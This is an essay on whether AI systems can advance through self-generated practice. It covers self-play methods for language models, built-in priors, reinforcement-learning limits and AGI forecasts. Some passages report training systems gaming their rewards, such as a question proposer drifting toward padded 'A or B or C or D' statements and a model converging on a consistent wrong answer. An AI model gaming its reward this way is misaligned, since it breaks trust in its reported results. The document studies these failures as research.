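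*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the code checker so that a model could set itself mathematics problems in ordinary language. It uses two copies of one pretrained model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 if half the answers agree, less if fewer or more do, and 0 if all do. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

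A model with 4 billion weights had improved by about 6.5 points on mathematics tests after three rounds, but its score dropped sharply in the fourth. Smaller models began to decline sooner, the smallest after a single round.

Part of the problem was that the Solver's most common answer was less often right as the questions got harder. Its accuracy, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o, fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. But wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate check the smallest model began to get worse when about 71 per cent of its answers were right, while the largest was still improving when fewer than half were.

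A loss of variety probably explains much of the rest. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions within a batch, so it can miss questions that are worded differently but need the same method. For example, a question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits leads to the same pair of equations as one about the wheels of cars and bicycles. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty fell during training while the questions increasingly repeated both earlier questions and the skills needed to answer them. Its system translates each question into a short program, compares it with the programs for past questions, and penalises similar ones. It was still improving after five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that the questions stop changing in any useful way early in training, and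 that the standard measures of diversity do not detect this.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest comparison, which ran six methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds. All six improved, levelled off and then got worse. With R-Zero, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at 43.0 per cent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 per cent by round 15. Over the same period, the average number of different correct solutions the model found in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75 to 56 per cent, which shows that the model had lost some of its ability to solve problems as well as variety in its solutions.

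Wang and colleagues could forecast the decline by training a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measuring how much harder the next round's were for it to predict. In the R-Zero run, the difference had dropped to zero by round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. From then on, the system was mostly training on material it could already produce. Stopping at that point prevents the decline but doesn't restart learning. Adding carefully chosen problems from outside restarted it and raised the average mathematics score by a further 2.1 points.

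The checks on proposed tasks matter even more than the rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a system much like Absolute Zero with and without the filter that rejects faulty programs. With the filter, the model's accuracy at predicting what programs print rose from 14 per cent to about 70, even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent whichever rewards they used. A model rewarded for agreement soon learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Even with a strict filter, the model eventually stopped improving because the proposer ran out of new problems.

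Proving theorems avoids the problem of wrong answers, since the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs. Chen and Li (*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, 2026) show mathematically that a system that proposes and proves its own theorems can exponentially increase the number it has proved, if the theorems are well connected. But many of the new theorems may be worthless, and Chen and Li note that such systems tend to drift towards artificially complicated ones.

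Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in a much longer run than earlier studies had tried, described in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave a model 3,323 statements to prove, mostly adapted from human mathematics problems. For each one the model couldn't yet prove, a copy of it called the Conjecturer wrote an easier related statement for it to practise on. When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on difficulty, it learned to write long statements of the form "A or B or C or D". These made up over 80 per cent of its output, compared with under 10 per cent of the original problems.

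To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a third copy, the Guide, which scored each practice statement for relevance and clarity. With it, the system stayed on course for 200 rounds, and its 7-billion-weight model eventually solved more of the problems than a related model almost a hundred times larger did in four attempts. The Guide's contribution was modest. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the problems with it and 65.5 per cent without it, and they treat differences of less than 1.1 points with caution.

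In one version, the Conjecturer never saw the unsolved problems and had no Guide. It produced plenty of difficult exercises, but the model that practised on them did no better than one that had practised only on the original problems. So the model's own choice of exercises helped only when people had supplied a goal. The researchers also repeatedly looked through the generated problems, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions.

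The most encouraging evidence for lasting improvement comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026), which added a Judge to the Challenger and Solver. The Judge scores every answer, so the system can also practise tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a story or giving advice. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers score badly, and the Solver gets a higher reward when they score well.

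A fixed Judge would soon limit the Solver's improvement, because it couldn't distinguish a good answer from a better one. J-Zero therefore trains the Judge too, using pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer questions. In the other kind, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer should be better than one the Solver produces by doing the whole task at once.

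These assumptions weren't always right. When Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, it chose the combined answer only 21 per cent of the time in the first round, rising later to between 70 and 80 per cent. The Solver's answer beat the Challenger's 88 per cent of the time at first and about 66 per cent later. So the Solver-Challenger pairs were reliable early in training, and the pairs with a combined answer became reliable as the Solver improved.

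J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds. Its average score had risen by 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and by 11.2 on open-ended ones. With a fixed Judge, the system improved for three rounds and then levelled off. R-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same study, and after three or four in other studies of the same 4-billion-weight model. Ten rounds is therefore an advance, although it doesn't show that the improvement would continue for a hundred.

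J-Zero also partly answers Schaul's worry that a closed system can't correct its own feedback. But the Judge began as an existing model of which answers people prefer, so people outside the system had already supplied much of its standard for a good answer.

### Agents that invent their own goals

Children often set themselves challenges, such as crossing a room without touching the floor, and nobody has to reward them for it. Colas and colleagues call an AI system *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and learns to achieve them. They define a goal as a description of what to achieve and a way to measure progress towards it. If the description is "stack the red block on the blue one", the agent also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded.

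An autotelic agent needs a way to choose among the goals it thinks of. It could prefer goals of medium difficulty, as R-Zero does, or goals unlike those it has tried. It could also prefer goals for which its success rate is changing, whether up or down. Researchers call this change *learning progress*. The table compares learning progress with Absolute Zero's reward, using invented figures for a robot arm.

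| Goal | Success last week | Success this week | Absolute Zero's reward | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Tie a knot | 80% | 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Throw a six with a die | 17% | 17% | 0.83 | 0 |
| Thread a needle | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The robot would keep throwing dice if it chose its goals by Absolute Zero's formula. If it followed learning progress instead, it would mostly stack blocks. It would also go back to tying knots, because it is forgetting how, and it would leave the needle until it could occasionally succeed. Learning progress is harder to measure than difficulty, because the robot has to attempt a goal many times, spread over time, before it can tell improvement from luck.

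Researchers have used learning progress as a reward since the 1990s, at first for improvements in prediction and later for improvements in skill. Cowsik and colleagues used a related principle to reward the generator in their self-play experiment.

Most of the agents in the survey were less independent than the word "autotelic" suggests, because their designers had fixed the form that goals could take, the way to measure success, or both. Colas and colleagues classed XLand among those with both fixed, although its software generated millions of tasks. Even the agents that learned to represent goals for themselves could represent only a narrow range of them, such as images of a scene they might bring about.

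Nearly all the agents also chose goals similar to things that had already happened to them. One exception, IMAGINE, learned language descriptions of goals and recombined them. Such an agent, if it knows the goals "push the red ball" and "lift the blue cube", could come up with "lift the red ball" before it had seen that happen. This is a small step, but it resembles how a person might think of something unusual to try.

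### Does general intelligence need its own ends?

An agent guided by learning progress chooses its own goals, but not the principle it uses to choose them. It can't decide to give up learning and help others instead. None of the systems described here chooses its ultimate goals, so if AGI requires that, none of them is close to being AGI.

In the podcast published by Sequoia Capital, Sutton called having a goal a "central part of intelligence". This does not imply that an agent must invent its own goals. In reinforcement learning, the field Sutton helped to found, the reward usually comes from outside the agent, and AlphaZero has a definite goal in this sense.

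Legg and Hutter's measure gives agents no credit for pursuing final goals of their own, because the environment supplies every reward. In their coin-guessing game, an agent that got bored and tried to make patterns with its guesses would lose points. Choosing good subgoals or practising the right things would raise its score only by helping it earn the environment's rewards. In ARC-AGI-3, players also have to work out what the goal is, but the game's designer has already set it.

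Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability. How much a system does without supervision depends partly on what people let it do, and they might use a very capable system only as an adviser. This seems right, since we don't consider a lawyer less intelligent because she pursues whatever her clients want. She still has to work out what they need, decide which questions to research, and learn about shipping or patents when a case requires it.

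One could object that the lawyer chose her profession and could leave it, whereas a system whose designers set all its goals is only a tool. On this view, calling even a very good tool generally intelligent would be like calling a calculator a mathematician.

Human drives also came from outside, since evolution gave people hunger, fear, curiosity and the wish for company. Even a pupil who gives up chess for the violin presumably switches because she enjoys music more, and she didn't choose to enjoy it. If getting its goals from outside makes something a tool, then people are tools too, and being a tool doesn't rule out general intelligence.

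A defender of the objection might answer that engineers build a system for a purpose, while evolution has no purpose. This difference is real, but it concerns where a system came from, not what it can do. If an accident produced an exact copy of AlphaZero, the copy would be no more generally intelligent than the original.

Unlike AlphaZero, people have many goals that can conflict, so they have to work out which matters most. They can turn against the drives evolution gave them, for example by going on hunger strike or using contraception, whereas AlphaZero can't decide that it would rather lose. But people do these things for the sake of something else they care about, such as a political cause or a career, and those concerns grew out of other drives and an upbringing that they didn't choose either.

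Human drives also leave people to decide almost everything about how to satisfy them. A hungry person can hunt, farm or earn money for food as an accountant. An AI instructed to win a game of chess has only its moves to decide. Critics are right that AlphaZero is only a tool, but that is because its goal is too narrow to require much intelligence of other kinds, not because people set the goal. The goal would be just as narrow if AlphaZero had chosen it.

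AGI probably doesn't need to choose its final goals, but it does need to choose subgoals and what to practise, because nobody can plan these in advance for every task a person might give it. Absolute Zero and J-Zero show that a system can choose what to practise without receiving new data from people. It is not yet known whether a system can do this for long and without the targets, filters and judges that people have supplied so far.

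Another difficulty is that a closed learner's goals would come from its own world. Colas and colleagues recommend that autotelic agents spend time among people, so that they learn to set goals that people care about. An agent that had learned only in the Game of Life might have set itself thousands of challenges involving gliders, none of them useful to anyone outside. To be useful after it left, it would have to take on goals from people. Practice in a closed environment can teach an agent to pursue goals it is given, as it did in XLand, at least when the goals concern the same simulated world.

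## How much prior knowledge is built in

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", DeepMind's 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, described the program as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that the designers had built in a good deal of knowledge beforehand. If he is right, AlphaZero's success is weaker evidence of what an AI can learn from self-generated data than it appears to be.

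### Marcus's checklist

Marcus sums up what any mind depends on in one line:

cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a machine, "innate" means present before learning starts. The formula doesn't specify how to measure or combine the four, so it is a checklist. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero, and *a* would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. No system can be completely blank, since by the No Free Lunch theorem a learner has to favour some patterns over others. The dispute is therefore about what kinds of things to build in, and how much.

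Marcus found a lot of built-in knowledge in AlphaGo Zero. Its programmers wrote the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. Its network also used *convolution*, which applies the same small pattern detector at every point. A three-by-three detector has nine weights for each input grid. With a separate detector at each of the 361 points of a Go board, the network would have 3,249 weights to learn for each grid, and it would have to learn separately in each corner that a certain shape of stones is weak. The designers could avoid this by using convolution because they knew that shapes in Go mean much the same wherever they occur. They also knew that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, and they used this in AlphaGo Zero's training.

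AlphaZero gave up the symmetries, which don't hold in chess. Marcus answers that people made this choice too, using what they knew about chess.

DeepMind's 2015 Atari program was closer to a blank slate. It had only the pixels, the score and the joystick controls, with no rules or tree search. Marcus assumed that it could not have learned Go as well as AlphaGo Zero did, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. He had no test to cite and only suspected that DeepMind had tried this and not reported the failure, but his inference is reasonable.

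### What later systems did without

Marcus thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more human knowledge. He also expected that a system for both board games and video games would need more built in than systems for either kind alone had. A year later, MuZero excelled at both kinds of game although its search had no access to the rules, which is strong evidence against his first prediction. The second prediction got some support, because MuZero needed extra parts of the network to learn what each move leads to. In the formula, *k* went down because the search no longer had the rules, and *a* went up because of the extra parts.

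| Built into AlphaGo Zero | What later systems did |
|---|---|
| Board symmetries | AlphaZero dropped them |
| Rules of the game | MuZero's search works without them, but people still tell it which moves are legal in the current position |
| Tree search | MuZero kept it; DreamerV3 does without it |
| Learning rule designed by people | a machine discovered Disco57 |
| Convolution | MuZero and DreamerV3 kept it |
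| Goal | people still set it in all of these systems |

Every system in the table keeps something from the left-hand column. But what remains is small when measured in bytes, since the rules of chess and the training algorithm together make a short program. AlphaZero is not quite a blank slate, but that alone is a weak criticism of it.

Marcus has a better point about the kind of knowledge the designers built in. A person who knows Go can say whether the stones on the board form a symmetrical pattern, play on a smaller board, or try to lose on purpose. AlphaZero's Go network can't do any of this without new training, because its built-in structure fits one game on one size of board, and people are born with nothing so specific. On this argument, AlphaZero is narrow partly because its priors are narrow, and a more general learner might need more priors.

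### How people play when nothing looks familiar

Prior knowledge gives people such an advantage that it distorts most comparisons between human and machine learning. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured this advantage in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They used a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Nobody tells the player the goal. The researchers disguised the game by changing its appearance or, in one version, how the ladders work, and gave each version to 120 new players.

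| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
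| All these visual clues disguised | 20 | 40 |

Disguising the physics mattered less. When Dubey and colleagues turned the screen so that things fell sideways, players took about 3 minutes, and reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. The most valuable single piece of knowledge was that the world contains distinct objects worth investigating. This is also among the most basic knowledge, and infants have some notion of it at two months.

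Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time. People finished the small game in about 3,000 inputs, or 6,500 with new textures. A reinforcement learning agent with an added reward for curiosity took about 4 million with either set of textures. The new textures didn't slow it down because it had no expectations about ladders or monsters. It did need nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to convolution. This supports Marcus's view that convolution counts as a prior.

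The experiment doesn't show that people learn quickly only because of what they already know. At the small game's rate, 20 minutes of play is roughly 60,000 inputs, so even in the fully disguised version of a bigger game, people needed something like a sixtieth of the agent's practice. This rough estimate probably makes people look faster than they were, since many gave up before finishing. Those who kept playing still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. Disguising the objects made people about eleven times slower, but the experiment doesn't explain the large gap that remained between them and the agent.

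A fair comparison between a human and a learner that starts with no prior knowledge would therefore have to disguise the task so that the human couldn't use theirs. ARC-AGI-3 instead relies by design on knowledge of objects, agents and number, which every human player has but a network with random weights lacks.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another of these games, a robot and a princess were visible, and rewards were hidden in empty space. All 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

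### Practice that starts from human text

The "zero" in Absolute Zero, the language model that writes its own programming exercises, refers only to the data people gave it after pretraining. Pretraining had already given it an enormous amount of prior knowledge, which Marcus calls *k*. To judge how strongly such a system supports the case for closed learning, we have to separate what it learned by practising from what it learned in pretraining.

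In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They compared each trained model with its *base model*, the pretrained model it started from, and gave both many attempts at every problem. A base model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes rare successes common, the trained model should do better when each model gets one attempt, but lose its lead when each gets 256.

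This is what happened. The table gives the percentage of competition mathematics problems that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved at different stages of training.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
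| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became four times as reliable on the problems it practised, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. On a 30-question contest, the base model solved 23 questions in up to 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems and found that most had at least one valid solution. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

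Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and had no such ceiling. They suggest that a language model's prior both helps and limits it. The prior makes sensible answers likely enough to earn rewards, but answers far from what the model already tends to write are usually nonsense, so training suppresses them.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its score on a standard test, MATH-500, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the ability that improved must have been in the model already. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from such rewards or got worse.

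The training method compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With random rewards, the effects should roughly cancel out. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probabilities, and show that it favours what the model already tends to do. This model often reasoned by writing Python code, which it couldn't run. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it did this and 28.0 per cent when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent.

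The switch to code can't explain the whole gain. If every answer had used code, with the original accuracy, the score would have been 60.9 per cent, but it reached 70.8. Memory may explain part of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test in which the model saw the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6 per cent of them, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. The model had evidently seen many of the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that much of the apparent gain only restored the score the model got without a distracting prompt format. On a contest written after the model's training data ended, the gains from random and other faulty rewards mostly disappeared.

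Pretraining can affect how well a model learns later even when it hasn't memorised the answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used freshly generated arithmetic problems and copies of one OLMo model saved at different points in its pretraining. Early copies barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later ones improved when rewarded for correct answers but not when rewarded at random. Once pretraining had moved on to selected high-quality material, random rewards sometimes worked too. Two copies that both scored 3.5 per cent at the start reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with rewards for correct answers, so pretraining had prepared one of them in a way that its initial score didn't reveal. These figures are for the best runs, and average gains can be much smaller. In one experiment with random rewards, the best of 16 runs went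 from 13.5 to 80 per cent, while the average gain was 4.5 points.

### The case that practice adds something new

The best reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks. They report that it solved problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains grew with longer training.

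A second reply attributes this result to the worked solutions that developers often show a model before reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a small model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning with and without this step. The range of problems the model could solve narrowed slightly when reinforcement learning followed worked solutions, but when they applied it directly to the pretrained model, scores rose on both one attempt and 32 attempts. The worked solutions can't fully explain the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues also skipped them in their mathematics experiments. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few for a base model to catch up. Bansal and colleagues also found that pretraining on more mathematics increased the benefit of reinforcement learning more than making the model over four times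 larger did, which is further evidence of how much prior knowledge matters.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because all its attempts earn the same reward and none is above average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) got round this by adding, in each of three rounds, worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The few dozen examples that produced this gain came from a teacher outside the system.

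In controlled experiments, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026, *Select and Improve*) taught models to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the models taught one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent, while the model taught both learned when to use each and exceeded 95 per cent. No model invented a method it hadn't seen.

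In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 52731 becomes 27315, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 52731 becomes 82731. The models did each almost perfectly but couldn't perform a sequence that mixed them. Reinforcement learning left two of the three models at zero on mixed sequences and raised the third to 48 per cent. Before this training, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. After 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, one of the models that had been stuck went from 6 to 45 per cent.

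Qu concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without saying what the model could do beforehand. This seems right, and it helps explain other conflicting results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could combine steps in arrangements they had never seen. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem needed both. Practice can make a rare success reliable and build on it, but only after a first success. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a version of this mathematically, showing that in the worst case a model needs exponentially many rewards to improve much on its base model.

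Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, so they may underestimate what large systems can do. A model that works on one problem for a long time can also build on its earlier steps, and many steps that are each within its reach can take it far from where it started.

### A dilemma for closed learning

Supporters of closed learning have to choose between imperfect examples. AlphaZero and AdA started with little built-in knowledge and learned without human data, but neither has shown any skill outside the games or simulation it trained in. Absolute Zero and similar systems answer questions on many subjects, but most of that breadth comes from human writing. Cowsik and colleagues' byte predictor falls between these two groups.

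A system that learns from rewards needs a first success, which explains much of this pattern. When two players choose chess moves at random, some games end in checkmate, so AlphaZero had useful feedback from the start. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost certainly never earn a reward. Pretraining on human text solves this problem, and so far it is the only solution that has produced great breadth.

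The dilemma applies to the systems people have built, but other kinds may be possible. People were generally intelligent long before anyone could write, so breadth doesn't require written knowledge. But they didn't develop in a closed environment, and evolution had already given them a great deal. A closed learner could also avoid the dilemma if its environment offered easy successes at first and harder ones later, across many kinds of task, though somebody would have to design that environment.

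### The environment as prior knowledge

Marcus's formula has no separate term for the environment. It includes the environment only through experience, *e*, which it treats as whatever happens to the learner. But in a closed environment, people have decided what can happen. If a programmer writes "unsupported objects fall" into an agent's network, the rule counts as prior knowledge. If she writes it into the simulator instead, the agent discovers it by dropping things, and it counts as experience even though the programmer still supplied the information.

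MuZero and DreamerV3 still rely on knowledge supplied from outside the network, which weakens the claim that successors to AlphaZero removed its priors. MuZero's search does not contain the rules of the game, but its training environment does, and MuZero learned their effects from it. DreamerV3 received twelve rewards on the way to a diamond in Minecraft, and these rewards also encode knowledge about the game.

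A child who works out that cups break has learned it, even though it was already true, so not everything in an environment should count as prior knowledge. But people can design a simulation to prepare a learner for a test, whereas nobody designed the physical world for that purpose. Chollet's idea of treating developers as part of the system gives a workable rule: an environment counts as prior knowledge to the extent that its designers knew the tasks the learner would later face. By this rule, a kitchen simulator provides a lot of prior knowledge for a test in kitchens but little for a test in contract law. The programming language in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment provides little for almost any task, which makes the experiment's modest results more interesting than their size suggests.

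Schools are also designed environments. Teachers choose and order the exercises, and they have a good idea of what the pupils will need. We don't think a doctor less intelligent for having been taught this way, but we expect her to cope with a patient whose condition isn't in the textbook.

### Whether prior knowledge counts against generality

Marcus takes the nativist view that general intelligence doesn't require starting from nothing. Animals are born with a great deal of prior knowledge. A young ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn about falling by trial and error, and human infants seem to start with some grasp of objects, number, places and other people's intentions. Since humans are the standard example of general intelligence, starting with nothing can't be a requirement. Marcus proposed ten things to build into AI, including objects, causality, paths and the weighing of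 costs against benefits. He rejects the reply that evolution is just slow learning, because evolution is one way creatures get prior knowledge rather than an alternative to having it.

Empiricists answer that built-in knowledge limits a mind to what its designers thought of, and that a general learner should find out the rest for itself. Yann LeCun took this position in a 2017 debate with Marcus and said that none of the ten items had to be innate. The human players who walked straight to the princess illustrate how prior knowledge can limit a learner. Marcus points out that LeCun became known for convolution, and that LeCun's 1989 paper on it began from the premise that good generalization requires some built-in knowledge of the task.

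Each side is right about a different kind of prior. It makes sense to object to priors that are specific to the test, such as the shape of a Go board. That knowledge helps with one game and is useless elsewhere, so it makes a learner narrower. But an expectation that the world contains lasting objects helps with a great many tasks, and it would raise a learner's score even on Legg and Hutter's measure if those tasks had enough weight.

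Prior knowledge weakens what we can infer from a performance. On the breadth view, a model that read the internet and then practised alone could be an AGI, but it would not be evidence that practice alone can produce one. A more informative experiment would start the learner with something like Marcus's short list and no human text, in an environment whose designers didn't know the final tasks. The list would give the learner a few early successes to build on, and it would have to learn any skills in language or law after leaving the environment.

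## What the answer means for forecasts of AGI

In October 2017, soon after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who had long disagreed about the future of AI, drew opposite conclusions from it. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought a single AI system might one day improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event he called "foom". Hanson, an economist, thought this very unlikely. He expected AI to advance as other industries do, with many companies building specialised parts and gradually accumulating knowledge of each field.

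### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side. People had built up and passed down knowledge of Go over centuries. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and was superhuman after three days of self-play. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, with one network instead of two. If progress depended on accumulated knowledge and specialised parts, removing them should have made the program worse. The speed also impressed Yudkowsky. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than all of them, without redesigning themselves.

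Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But he pointed out that human players had the same rules and still took centuries to develop their knowledge of the game. He said a sceptic might respond that the environment outside board games could contain "lots of empirical bits" that an AI would find very hard to learn, however fast it could think. An empirical bit is a piece of contingent information, such as the load at which a certain cable snaps. Yudkowsky proposed that anyone who relied on this assumption should write it down and look out for evidence against it.

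Hanson replied that the important question was how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that do particular jobs far better than people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition to them and expected more to follow. But most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he thought the details of how they are combined mattered more than any one tool. In his view, finding another tool therefore did little to help predict when AI would be able to do everything.

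Nine years later, Yudkowsky looks closer to the truth about design than Hanson. MuZero and DreamerV3 covered more kinds of task than AlphaZero with less help from engineers. Language models went much further, since one type of network, trained mainly to predict text, can translate, write software and prove theorems. Hanson had estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries, which now seems far too long.

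Hanson looks closer to the truth about how much content a broad system needs. The broadest systems got their breadth from accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without, and no descendant of AlphaGo Zero has matched them. They also contain an enormous amount of detail, as Hanson thought a broad system must, although it came from training rather than from engineers. No single system has moved far ahead of the rest of the world, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close competitors.

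The evidence on empirical bits is mixed. Language models absorbed much of what people had written over thousands of years in a few months of training, so recorded bits are not hard for an AI to learn. Yudkowsky wanted people to look out for this kind of evidence. But many bits haven't been recorded, and faster thinking can't always shorten the time needed to collect them. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If each game had been a day-long laboratory experiment, running a thousand at once would have taken 120 years. A clever system would need far fewer experiments, but it couldn't make a slow one finish early. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) discusses clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. It adds that people could try to make the trials faster, so even this limit may not be fixed.

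### How definitions move the date

People who forecast "AGI" often have different events in mind, unlike Yudkowsky and Hanson, who were arguing about the same one. Whether success in a closed environment would bring AGI closer depends on which event the forecaster means.

The forecasting site Metaculus deals with this by listing conditions. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI (Metaculus, 2023) requires "a single unified software system" that can do several things most graduates could do easily. It must pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Other conditions involve common-sense reading and a school mathematics exam. The system must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen in less than 100 hours of play.

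A second, harder question is when the first "general AI system" will be devised. In the wording copied by Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it pictures and sound. It must also do well on expert-level questions and programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions.

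A learner without any human data would fail both sets of conditions as soon as it had to hold a conversation. Montezuma's Revenge is the only item it could attempt directly from its closed environment, but the 100-hour limit rules out practice on AlphaZero's scale. The mind from the sealed simulation would also fail, although it might pass after a few years of learning English. A system that began with human text and then received nothing more could pass immediately, because neither question's conditions depend on how a system learned.

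The conditions test breadth but hardly any learning. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* makes the same criticism of the harder question, which a rigid model might satisfy without being able to develop new capabilities for itself. Traders in that very small betting market put the chance that the question was too weak at 76 per cent.

At the end of October 2025, the median forecast for the harder question, in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was June 2033. The forecasters put half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. These figures predate all the results of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would forecast now.

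Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The corresponding year for the full automation of labour was 2116, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Different groups answered the two questions, and both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. Perhaps "task" suggests something short with a clear result, while "occupation" suggests the work of a surgeon or a head teacher, which takes years of experience and involves dealing with people. If so, the gap reflects the difference between problems that suit closed learning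 and problems that don't.

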